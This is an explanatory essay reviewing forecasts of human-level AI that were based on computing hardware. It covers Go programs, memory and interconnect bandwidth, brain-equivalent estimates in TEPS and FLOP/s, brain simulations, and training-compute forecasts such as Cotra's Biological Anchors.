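Go is harder to search than chess. Players place stones on a board with 361 points, and a typical turn offers at least 200 choices. Scoring a position is also harder, because a program has to look several moves ahead to find out which stones the opponent can capture. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. Ten years later, the best programs still lost to good amateurs, and leading Go programmers dismissed brute-force search.

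Hsu thought they were repeating the mistake of the early chess researchers. He began with the size of the search. Alpha-beta pruning reduces the number of choices per ply to about its square root. Null-move pruning evaluates a position as if the player had skipped a turn, and abandons the line if the player would still be clearly ahead. Together, the two techniques reduce the number to about its fourth root. For 200 choices that is just under four, less than the factor of six in chess, so a machine as fast as Deep Blue could already look 12 plies ahead in Go.

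Scoring the final positions took the most computation. Hsu estimated that each might require a search of 1,000 to 1 million further positions, provided that the program saved its conclusions about local battles and reused them. In the worst case, the machine had to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He reached that figure by multiplying three factors of 100. A modern chip could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue, 480 such chips would add at least another factor of 100, and Moore's law would add a third within ten years. The machine would then search over 100 trillion positions per second, though his gut feeling was that a trillion would be enough.

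Nobody built that machine. Go programmers had already begun to use Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays out many partly random games from a position and counts how often each side wins. This method doesn't need a hand-written evaluation function. IEEE Spectrum (2014) describes a 2009 game in which the program Fuego, which was given little more than the rules, put a Go master in serious trouble. That game was on a small 9-by-9 board, and the full board remained much harder.

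AlphaGo added neural networks to this kind of search. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, and both had learned from huge numbers of games. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1, fulfilling Hsu's prediction a year before its deadline.

Hsu's unit, positions per second, would have been very misleading for AlphaGo. In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, but it did far more arithmetic on each one. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Hsu's trillion positions per second would have been 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed, so he was surprisingly close on the amount of hardware, though this may be a coincidence. The 7,500 figure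 is a crude count. It treats each of AlphaGo's specialised AI chips as 16 processors, although each has about 65,000 multiplying units, and it leaves out the computing used for training.

The change of method may also help explain why computing power was a weaker predictor of playing strength in Go, where it accounts for 49% of the variation in ratings, compared with 88% in chess.

### When speed predicts ability

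Chess shows that a hardware metric can forecast an ability well when programmers keep the same basic method and can measure the result. From the 1970s to Deep Blue, the strongest machines all searched as many positions as they could, and programmers could see from each match what the extra speed had achieved. The same conditions hold in weather forecasting, where forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, solve physical equations for each, and learn within days how wrong they were. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, and that computing power explained 94% of the variation.

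Forecasters of human-level AI had no working method and no scale for measuring progress, so they could not tell how much closer, if at all, a tenfold increase in speed had brought them. Chess seemed to offer a substitute because people had long treated it as a test of general intelligence. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* suggests that this is partly why Deep Blue's victory seemed so significant.

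But the conditions that made chess easy to forecast also made it unlike most other tasks. The rules are short, both players see the whole board, and a program can list every legal move and compute its exact result. DARPA's driverless vehicle had no such list when it reached a muddy road, so a faster search would not have helped it.

Deep Blue's speed was also of little use outside chess. Its chess chips had the board built into their circuits, which generated moves and recognised features such as trapped pieces, and they could not run other programs. Moravec, who cited the machine's chess performance in support of his brain estimate, rated the chips at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS for chess, but the machine's general-purpose processors at only 1,000 MIPS. Hsu and his colleagues had written that Deep Thought "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing", and Deep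 Blue did not learn from its games either.

The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord went further, arguing that computers might come to beat grandmasters regularly but would never match human intelligence, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue* (1998). Deep Blue supports only the weaker conclusion that a machine can master chess without being able to do anything else. Its limits came from its particular method, so they aren't evidence about machines that learn.

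AlphaGo's skill was just as narrow, but its training method was more widely useful. Fortune (2018) reports that AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, without studying human players. DeepMind then used the same approach for chess. Self-play works well for board games because the program can produce as many games as it needs and the rules determine who won.

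## Forecasts from memory bandwidth and interconnect

Communication between processors slows down many large computers, as it did Deep Blue. Two forecasts from 2015 tried to allow for this. AI Impacts estimated how many messages pass between the brain's neurons and expected hardware with the same capacity to become affordable between 2022 and 2029. By late 2026, prices had fallen far too slowly to fit that forecast. The AI researcher Tim Dettmers rated supercomputers on a benchmark limited by data movement. He calculated that they would match the brain in 2037, 2053 or 2078, and thought the last date the most realistic. His dates were late mostly because he used a very high estimate of the brain's computing power.

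### Why processors wait for data

A processor can only add or multiply numbers that have reached it. It keeps a little data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetches the rest from main memory, which is larger and slower. In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeat an argument that William Wulf and Sally McKee made in 1995. Suppose a program has to fetch one in five data items from main memory. If each fetch takes more than five cycles of the processor's clock, the fetches alone determine how long the program takes, so faster arithmetic doesn't speed it up.

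Distance is part of the reason. The levels of cache in a processor all use the same technology, but, as Dettmers points out, the larger ones are slower because signals travel farther to reach them. Data from another computer travels farther still.

How much memory bandwidth matters depends on the program. Gholami and colleagues compared BERT-Base and GPT-2, two language models of similar size that need about the same number of operations. BERT processes all the tokens of a text together, so it can use each parameter many times after fetching it once. GPT-2 writes one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters again for each one. GPT-2 took much longer on the same processor, a difference that could not have been predicted from the number of operations.

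The problem has grown because arithmetic speed has improved faster than the rate at which memory and interconnect can deliver data. The table gives doubling times calculated from two sets of measurements. Gholami and colleagues covered about twenty years of server hardware, and Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered 47 AI chips.

| Quantity | Doubling time, Gholami | Growth in ten years | Doubling time, Epoch AI | Growth in ten years |
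|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed | 1.3 years | 240-fold | 2.3 years | 20-fold |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.9 years | 10-fold | 4.1 years | 5-fold |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 4.1 years | 5-fold | not given | not given |

The two rates for arithmetic differ largely because of number formats. Epoch AI compared chips at the same precision and found that moving from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits brought a further tenfold gain. Gholami and colleagues used each chip's peak speed, which includes such gains.

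The choice among these metrics can matter more to a forecast than the choice of brain estimate. At the rates Gholami and colleagues found, a thousandfold improvement takes 13 years for arithmetic, 29 for memory bandwidth and 41 for interconnect.

### Counting the brain's messages

AI Impacts wanted a brain estimate that did not depend on how many operations a neuron performs, because nobody knows. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* instead uses traversed edges per second, the measure behind the Graph 500 ranking of supercomputers. In that benchmark, a computer builds a huge random network of points and links, then follows the links outward from a starting point. Its score is the number of links it follows per second. In the brain, the equivalent is a spike crossing a synapse:

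TEPS = number of synapses × average spikes per second

With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons that each fire 0.1 to 2 times per second, the brain performs 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. This method counts a spike at every synapse it reaches, whereas Schwartz's bandwidth figure counted each spike only once, as it left the neuron.

The result spans a factor of 36, far less than the factor of 10¹⁶ between published estimates of the brain in FLOP/s. AI Impacts had other reasons to think communication limited the brain, since the brain spends at least 10% of its energy on sending signals and a substantial part of its mass consists of the fibres that carry them. AI Impacts also considered that specialised chips could make arithmetic much cheaper than a forecaster expects, but expected them to help communication less.

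The comparison treats following a link as equivalent to transmitting a spike, although a spike's timing may carry extra information. It also assumes that the shape of the network makes little difference, though the benchmark's networks had about 32 links per point and a neuron has thousands. It leaves out whatever happens inside a neuron, so it gives only a minimum requirement for simulating the brain.

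In November 2014 the fastest computer on the benchmark, IBM's Sequoia, reached 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, already inside the brain's range. The remaining question was price. A billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, so the brain's performance cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. AI Impacts guessed that the price would fall tenfold every four years. To match a $100-an-hour worker, it had to fall 47-fold to 1,700-fold:

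4 × log₁₀(47) = 6.7 years, and 4 × log₁₀(1,700) = 12.9 years

AI Impacts summarised this as seven to fourteen years, although the upper figure rounds to thirteen.

Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, compared the result with forecasts based on operations. Hardware matching the brain was already available for $100 an hour by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and about four years away by Kurzweil's. Measuring communication therefore moved the forecast date only a few years later. Grace called the assumed growth rate a "fairly wild guess", and it turned out to be the weakest part of the forecast.

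### What the same performance cost in 2026

In November 2025, a cluster of 8,192 H100 chips in Dallas ranked first in the Graph 500 with 410 trillion TEPS, according to NVIDIA. That is 17 times Sequoia's score and nearly two thirds of AI Impacts' highest estimate for the brain.

Renting a cluster of that many chips would cost roughly $22,400 to $28,900 an hour at mid-October 2026 prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

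| Cost per hour | 2015 | 2026, transactions | 2026, advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| One billion TEPS | $0.26 | $0.055 | $0.071 |
| Brain, low estimate | $4,700 | $990 | $1,270 |
| Brain, high estimate | $170,000 | $35,000 | $45,000 |

The price fell about fivefold in eleven and a half years. At the rate AI Impacts assumed, it would have fallen about 700-fold. Four years after the earliest predicted date, even hardware that matches the low estimate still costs ten times the target of $100 an hour. The price of hardware that matches the high estimate would have to fall another 350-fold by 2029 to meet the latest predicted date. If the actual pace continues, hardware that matches the low estimate will reach the target price in the early 2040s.

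These two prices are not fully comparable, because rents include the owner's profit and demand for AI has kept them high. The H100 also dates from 2022, so newer chips may do better. But together, such corrections would have to exceed a factor of a hundred for the assumed growth rate to be correct.

TEPS also has a weakness that AI Impacts did not fully anticipate, which is that it doesn't measure how large a network the machine can hold. Graph500's *November 2025 Green* (2025) ranks computers by energy efficiency on small networks. The top entry is a single 64-core computer that reached 1.8 trillion TEPS on 83 watts. Ten of these would match the low estimate for the brain on about 830 watts. But the network in that test had only 67 million points, fewer than one for every thousand neurons in the brain.

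The Dallas cluster handled 35 trillion links, between a ninth and a fifth of the number of synapses in the brain. Its chips have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 655 terabytes in total. That is two to four bytes per synapse, less than the five Schwartz had allowed. A forecast in TEPS therefore also needs a memory requirement.

### Dettmers's three dates

Dettmers shared AI Impacts' concern but still measured computers in arithmetic operations, using a different benchmark. The usual one, LINPACK, makes large machines look faster because it needs little communication relative to its arithmetic. He used the newer High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), which moves much more data per operation and is closer to everyday scientific programs. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, did 34 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on LINPACK but only 0.58 × 10¹⁵ on HPCG.

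Dettmers put the brain at 1.075 × 10²¹ operations per second, almost two million times the HPCG score. That is 21 doublings.

| Basis for the growth rate | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Moore's Law" | about 1 year | 2037 |
| Growth over the previous 60 years | 1.8 years | 2053 |
| Expected slowdown | 3 years | 2078 |

The first date is too early for the law it is based on. It requires 21 doublings in 22 years, or roughly one a year. Doubling every 18 months would give a date of about 2047, and doubling every two years would give 2057.

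Dettmers favoured the last date because network bandwidth doubled about every three years and he expected it to become the main limit. When a neural network is trained on many computers, each one usually works on different examples and calculates how the parameters should change. The computers must then combine their results before the next step, so adding more of them can slow training if the links are slow. For this reason, he thought even HPCG overestimated the performance of AI programs, and that a date after 2100 was possible.

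The next table separates the effect of the benchmark from that of the brain estimate. It repeats the calculation with LINPACK, and with Carlsmith's later estimate that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the brain.

| Brain estimate | Benchmark | Doublings needed | Date at 1.8 years each | Date at 3 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | HPCG | 21 | 2053 | 2078 |
| 10²¹ | LINPACK | 15 | 2042 | 2060 |
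| 10¹⁵ | HPCG | 0.8 | 2016 | 2017 |
| 10¹⁵ | LINPACK | none | already reached | already reached |

Changing the benchmark adds six doublings, or 11 to 18 years. The higher brain estimate adds 20 doublings, or 36 to 60 years. It also increases the delay from slow growth, which is 25 years when 21 doublings remain but only one year when less than one doubling remains. Bandwidth was a real problem, but it could delay the date by decades only because Dettmers had set the target so high.

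Growth has since been closer to his middle rate than to his slowest. TOP500's June 2026 ranking, *HPCG* (2026), lists the Chinese supercomputer LineShine first with 22 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. That is 38 times Tianhe-2's score, or one doubling every 2.1 years. At this pace, computers would reach 10²¹ operations per second in about 2059.

He was right that useful speed would lag behind peak speed. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists LineShine at 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on LINPACK, 65 times Tianhe-2's result. The best HPCG score has fallen from 1.7% to 1% of the best LINPACK score.

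### Byrnes's objection to the brain estimate

In 2021 Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, examined how Dettmers had reached 10²¹. Dettmers compared each neuron to a small image-recognition network, because the branches that receive a neuron's signals can process them before they reach the cell body. The most complicated neurons in his model were Purkinje cells in the cerebellum. He gave each one 100,000 synapses and about 10,000 branches, and allowed for signals from the last five time steps.

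As Byrnes understood the calculation, Dettmers multiplied all these numbers together. For one Purkinje cell:

100,000 synapses × 10,000 branches × 5 × 5 = 25 billion operations per time step

This amounts to a separate calculation for each synapse-branch pair. Byrnes objected that most synapses are not on any given branch. A program could add up the signals on each branch and then pass the totals towards the cell body. The work would then grow with the number of synapses plus branches (110,000) instead of their product (a billion).

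He also saw no need for the factor of 25. A program can store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, without comparing every recent moment with every other. It can also skip most synapses, because they have been silent for the past few hundred milliseconds. Together these changes cut the estimate roughly 50,000-fold, to about 2 × 10¹⁶.

LineShine reached that level on HPCG in June 2026. Byrnes warned against treating the lower number as his own estimate, because he had only checked someone else's estimate for mistakes. He considered the true requirement an open question and deferred to Carlsmith's report.

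Dettmers had called 10²¹ a minimum because it left out much of a neuron's chemistry, such as genes that switch on and off. That chemistry would matter for an exact copy of a brain, but Byrnes argued that building an AI on the brain's principles would be far easier than working out all its biology. Dettmers stood by his forecast, and by 2021 he believed human-level AI was physically impossible on ordinary computers.

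### How engineers reduced the data traffic

The data-movement problem was better founded than the brain estimate, but engineers found several ways around it. The simplest is batching, which means serving many users at once. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit parameters, which takes at least 20 H100s to store. Each chip needs about 27 milliseconds to read its 80 gigabytes of memory at 3 trillion bytes per second. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy 0.2% of the time. If the chip processes 500 users' tokens together, it reads each parameter once and uses it 500 times, so the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading.

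Batching helps a company with many customers more than it helps someone running a model alone. It also does nothing for a brain simulation that has to run as a single mind.

Using fewer bits per number also helped, and Gholami and colleagues report that language models lose little accuracy when they run at 4 bits. Dettmers helped ease the limit he had warned about through his research on which number formats work best with language models.

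Programmers can also trade plentiful arithmetic for scarce memory. During training, a network normally stores the intermediate results of every layer to calculate corrections later. Discarding most of these results and recalculating them when needed cuts memory use by up to a factor of five, with about 20% more arithmetic.

Manufacturers meanwhile stacked memory chips and placed them next to the processor. This high-bandwidth memory has many more connections than ordinary memory modules, and much shorter ones. In 2015 Dettmers expected stacking to help but saw no later development that would. Between the H100 of 2022 and the Rubin of 2026, bandwidth per processor rose about sixfold, compared with 2.6-fold at the historical rate of 1.6-fold every two years. The speed of 16-bit arithmetic rose only fourfold, so the memory problem became slightly less severe for that kind of arithmetic. Part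 of the bandwidth gain came from joining two pieces of silicon in one package, so bandwidth for each piece rose about threefold.

Links between computers improved at almost exactly the pace Dettmers expected. The fastest InfiniBand links, a common type of network in supercomputers, went from 100 billion bits per second in 2015 to 800 billion in 2025, or three doublings in ten years. AI companies worked around this limit by sending more traffic over short links inside a machine or a rack. Epoch AI notes that recent AI chips often come with their makers' own connections, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, which carry far more data than ordinary ones.

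Software for communication improved too. The record run in Dallas used just over 1,000 computers, while a comparable entry in the top ten used about 9,000. NVIDIA explains its programmers let the graphics chips send messages to the network without going through the central processor. Hundreds of thousands of small tasks could then send messages at once, instead of hundreds.

### Dettmers's later view of hardware limits

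In December 2025 Dettmers argued that improvements in AI hardware were nearly exhausted. In his view, graphics chips' performance relative to cost peaked around 2018, and later gains came from one-time features such as 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic, matrix-multiplication circuits, and stacked memory. He thought improvements in linking chips within a rack would run out in 2026 or 2027. AI developers would then have one or two years of useful scaling left, because each further step in ability would need exponentially more money.

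The argument about number formats is strong, because designers have already gone from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and they cannot halve a number's length many more times. The prediction that chips would stop improving looks weaker. Rubin has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra, released only a year earlier, and its 16-bit speed is four times the H100's, a gain that does not come from shorter numbers. Dettmers was writing about performance per dollar, though, and a faster chip may also cost more.

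Dan Fu, who leads low-level software work at the cloud company Together AI, replied within a week. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu says that developers use current chips very inefficiently and that designing software and hardware together will bring the next tenfold improvement. Well-optimised programs typically use 35% to 50% of a chip's peak arithmetic speed, so perfect software could make them at most three times faster. A tenfold gain is possible for the worst programs, which use about 10%, but well-optimised ones would also need better hardware or methods that require less computation. Together AI sells this kind of optimisation, so it has an interest in the more optimistic view.

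Dettmers concluded that human-level AI, which he defines to include physical work, will never happen. Yet in January 2026 he wrote that AI agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. The computers of that time were tens of thousands of times too slow on HPCG to match his brain estimate of 10²¹ operations per second, but AI systems running on them could do much of a professional's writing and programming.

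### Brain simulations and memory capacity

In other forecasts the main constraint was memory capacity rather than bandwidth. In November 2009 IBM researchers led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of 1.6 billion neurons and 8.9 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex contains. It ran on a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, filled almost all of the machine's 144 terabytes of memory, and was hundreds of times slower than a living brain. IBM extrapolated the growth of supercomputers and expected to simulate a human-sized cortex, with about 200 trillion synapses, in real time by about 2019.

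The 2009 simulation used about 16 bytes per synapse. At that rate, a human-scale simulation needs 3.2 million gigabytes, 22 times as much memory as the 2009 machine had. Graph500 lists Japan's Fugaku, from 2020, with 4.9 million gigabytes. IBM expected a human-scale simulation to need roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run in real time, which Frontier reached in 2022. The forecast date for the hardware was therefore one year early for memory and three years early for speed.

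Modha's team came close to the intended size in 2012, when it simulated 137 trillion synapses on Sequoia. The simulation used very simple neurons and ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. It did not think or perceive, and Dettmers criticised brain simulations in general for this reason. Researchers check whether the simulated signals resemble recordings from real brains, but they cannot tell what the signals mean, and the simulated synapses store no memories. A smaller simulation that could recognise objects would have been better evidence about AI.

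In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss university EPFL, made an even bolder forecast, telling a conference in Oxford that scientists could build a detailed model of the human brain within ten years. His Blue Brain Project reproduced each neuron's branching shape and electrical behaviour, whereas IBM treated a neuron as a single point. Markram called IBM's announcement a hoax. By Sandberg and Bostrom's figures, his level of detail needs about 10,000 times as much computing as IBM's.

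In 2013 the European Union chose Markram's Human Brain Project for ten years of funding, with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Two years later his group published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex. The human brain has almost three million times as many. By then hundreds of neuroscientists had protested against the project's aims and management, and Markram lost control of it. The project turned towards shared data and computing tools and ended in 2023 without a simulated human brain.

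This failure resulted from a lack of data rather than hardware. Markram's model required the shapes, types and connections of neurons throughout the brain, and neuroscientists had measured only a small fraction of them. IBM avoided the problem by using simple neurons and approximate connections, which is why its forecast could be nearly right about hardware but reveal little about intelligence.

### Where data movement still limits AI

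Memory bandwidth limited language models in 2025 and 2026 mainly when they wrote long answers. To produce each token, a model rereads stored data about every earlier token in the conversation. Batching doesn't reduce this reading because users share the model's parameters but each has their own stored data. Dettmers considers moving this data efficiently between chips one of the most important problems in AI infrastructure.

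When a model processes a user's text, rather than generating an answer, it can handle all of the text at once and keep the arithmetic units busy. In 2025 NVIDIA announced a version of Rubin for this stage, so that other chips with faster memory could generate the answer. Dividing the work this way gets more out of the same hardware but doesn't change the peak speed or bandwidth on any data sheet.

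Memory capacity has become a harder limit. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) report in *The Memory Wall* that the number of bits per unit area of ordinary memory chips once grew about 100-fold per decade, but only doubled in the most recent one. Gholami and colleagues found that every two years between 2018 and 2022, the largest language models grew 410-fold while the memory of a single AI chip doubled. Developers closed the gap by spreading models over more chips, which increased traffic between the chips.

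Some companies avoid separate memory chips. The newest processor from the chip maker Groq reads data from built-in memory at 150 trillion bytes per second, nearly eight times Rubin's rate. This memory takes up so much space that each processor holds only a tiny part of a large model, and the links between processors become critical instead.

Groq's processor has no high-bandwidth memory, so a chart of that memory's total bandwidth would count it as zero. A 2026 proposal would therefore replace the single trend line with a separate model for each type of chip, tracking what limits the design, how quickly manufacturing improves, and how much of the peak speed real programs use. This would have helped Dettmers, who had to guess which limit would matter sixty years ahead. However, the approach gives no single number to extrapolate, and forecasters would still have to guess which type of chip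 will succeed.

Others want to keep a general measure but change the unit. US export controls already multiply a chip's operations by the bit length of the numbers it operates on, as Epoch AI does. A more ambitious proposal would measure how much each operation reduces uncertainty about its result, in bits. An operation that always gives the same answer would count as no work, and the same unit could describe both calculation and communication. But the amount of work would then depend on the data a program processes. A data sheet could list only a chip's maximum, and forecasters would again have to estimate how much of it real programs use.

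## Training compute and what neural networks can do

Most of the forecasts discussed so far estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level mind and ignored the computation needed to create one. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used it to forecast human-level AI in the 2050s. By early 2026 that date looked about twenty years too late. The abilities of language models track training compute fairly well, but Cotra underestimated how quickly better methods would get more out of each operation.

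### The cost of learning

A language model learns by guessing the next token in a text, over and over. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its guess. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations. This gives a standard approximation:

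training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama-3.1-405B, one of the models that did well in the imitation game, on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

An NVIDIA H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. At 40% of that speed, one chip would need 3,000 years to train the model, while 16,000 chips would need about ten weeks.

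Carlsmith's best guess is that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which adds up to about 10²⁴ in its first thirty years. Training Llama took roughly 40 times as many operations.

### Why training compute outgrew chip speed

Moravec and Kurzweil held the budget fixed at $1,000, so all the growth in their forecasts came from better chips. Developers who want more training compute can also buy more chips and run them for longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figure, the price-performance of typical research chips grew only 1.4-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 2.9 a year came mainly from higher spending and longer training runs.

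| Source of growth | Per year | Over ten years | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chips, fixed budget | 1.4-fold | 29-fold | 21 years |
| Training compute of notable models | 4.1-fold | 1.3-million-fold | 5 years |

Spending cannot grow at this rate for long. If it rises 2.9-fold a year, the cost of a training run goes from $100 million to about $20 billion in five years. A forecast based on training compute therefore has to predict both how much investors will spend and how fast chips will improve.

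### Scaling laws

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. If the model typically gives the right token a probability of one eighth, its loss is ln 8, or about 2.1. Its perplexity is 8, which means its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, falls as a power law in training compute, data and parameters. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cuts the loss by the same percentage, which is 11% if the exponent is 0.05. Developers can train a few small models and extrapolate from them to estimate the loss of a large model before they pay to train it. Chess programmers had a similar guide in the rating gain from each extra ply of search, but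 it applied only to chess.

The first scaling law allocated too much compute to larger models and too little to more data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the earlier work went wrong partly because the test models were small and the count left out some of their parameters. They calculate that the correction reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten over much of the range that developers use. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in quality because one developer divided it poorly between parameters and data.

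### Training compute and test scores

A model can predict text well without being able to do useful work, so the relationship between training compute and test scores is better evidence. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimated training compute with the formula above and used scores from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. With developer and release date held constant, ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.2. At that rate, a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute.

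Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all the models and 45% among models from major developers. For the best models of each period, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

Individual models vary widely in how efficiently they use compute. Even among models from the same developer, and after the same allowances, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. On hard mathematics problems, the factor was 186. This variation makes it difficult to predict how good a particular model will be, but a 41-fold difference shifts a forecast date by only 2.6 years when training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew only as fast as price-performance, the same difference would shift the date by 11 years.

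Better data explains part of the variation. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about the same training compute as GPT-3, a model five years older, but scores much higher on MMLU, an earlier version of the exam. Another cause is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT with 3% as much training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT.

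As with chess programs, some of the gains that such comparisons attribute to compute may come from other improvements. A company that pays for an expensive training run probably also gives that model its best data and engineers. MMLU-Pro contains only multiple-choice questions, and a high score does not show that a model can carry out a long project.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Cotra's report *Biological Anchors* estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level model with the methods of 2020, using several biological quantities as guides. One guide combined the computing power of the human brain with how far ahead the model would have to plan. A model that learns from year-long tasks needs much more computation for each training example than one that learns from tasks lasting a second. Another guide was the total computation done by all nervous systems over the course of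 evolution. Cotra weighted the resulting estimates by how plausible she found each one and combined them.

She then projected effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If a developer uses 100 times as many operations as in 2020, and new methods need only a third as many operations for the same result, effective compute has risen 300-fold. She projected growth from higher spending, cheaper computing and algorithmic progress. In her model, human-level AI becomes affordable in the year when the effective compute of the largest training run reaches the requirement.

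According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who later extended her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, through a 3.6-fold rise in training compute and a threefold gain in efficiency. The forecast figure is doubtful because it matches the measured growth in training compute alone. Davidson's original model used about 2.5-fold.

A rough calculation supports the lower number. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the forecast concerned a further 10¹²-fold increase. The table shows how long that increase takes at a steady growth rate.

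| Yearly growth in effective compute | Basis | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's original model | 30 | 2050 |
| 3.6-fold | Forecast according to Astral Codex Ten | 22 | 2042 |
| 10.7-fold | Measured, according to Astral Codex Ten | 12 | 2032 |
| 12.3-fold | 4.1-fold for compute, threefold for efficiency | 11 | 2031 |

Only the first row comes close to Cotra's date in the 2050s, so her forecast was probably further off than the comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 suggests. This is not proof, because her growth rates changed over time. Underestimating algorithmic progress is still the largest error. Measured in factors of ten, it accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall if the forecast was 3.6-fold and a little over half if it was 2.5-fold. The rest comes from training compute, which grew faster than forecast partly because developers lengthened their training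 runs, a possibility both forecasters had left out.

Using measured growth rates alone moves the date in Davidson's model only to late 2034. The rest of the shift to the revised date of 2030 comes from a new starting point, the judgment that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The evidence for that judgment is much weaker than the evidence for the growth rates.

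Faster growth in training compute also makes the predicted date depend less on the compute requirement. If Cotra's requirement was a thousand times too low, the predicted date moves seven and a half years later when compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but only three years later when it grows 10.7-fold.

### Why algorithmic progress is hard to measure

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that matching AlexNet, a leading network of 2012, took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. The computation needed had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 1.3-fold a year. She reasoned that researchers can tune their methods for a well-defined test, but not for a human-level model that did not yet exist. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on any other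 main component.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the slow progress in her evidence to the choice of task. Later research found that the measured pace of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy. This explains her result but does not establish the correct rate for language models.

Estimates of algorithmic progress in language models still differ widely. A 2024 study by Epoch AI found that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023, though other reasonable statistical models gave very different results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all of which have the required computation halving every six to eight months. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI put the rate at tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold.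 His figure includes post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

Much of the disagreement is about what to hold fixed. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach looked at a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. With the data and model size fixed, progress was about 1.6-fold a year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) changed the data too. They trained small models with different combinations of publicly known training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computation needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold, for a combined 44-fold reduction over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

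MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls much faster, by 16- to 60-fold a year. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. The next table repeats the trillionfold calculation with each rate, assuming training compute grows 3.6-fold a year.

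| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Guess for a human-level model | 1.3-fold | 2038 |
| Gundlach | Same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 2036 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, with better data | 1.9-fold | 2034 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Language models before post-training | 3-fold | 2032 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All stages of training | 10-fold | 2028 |
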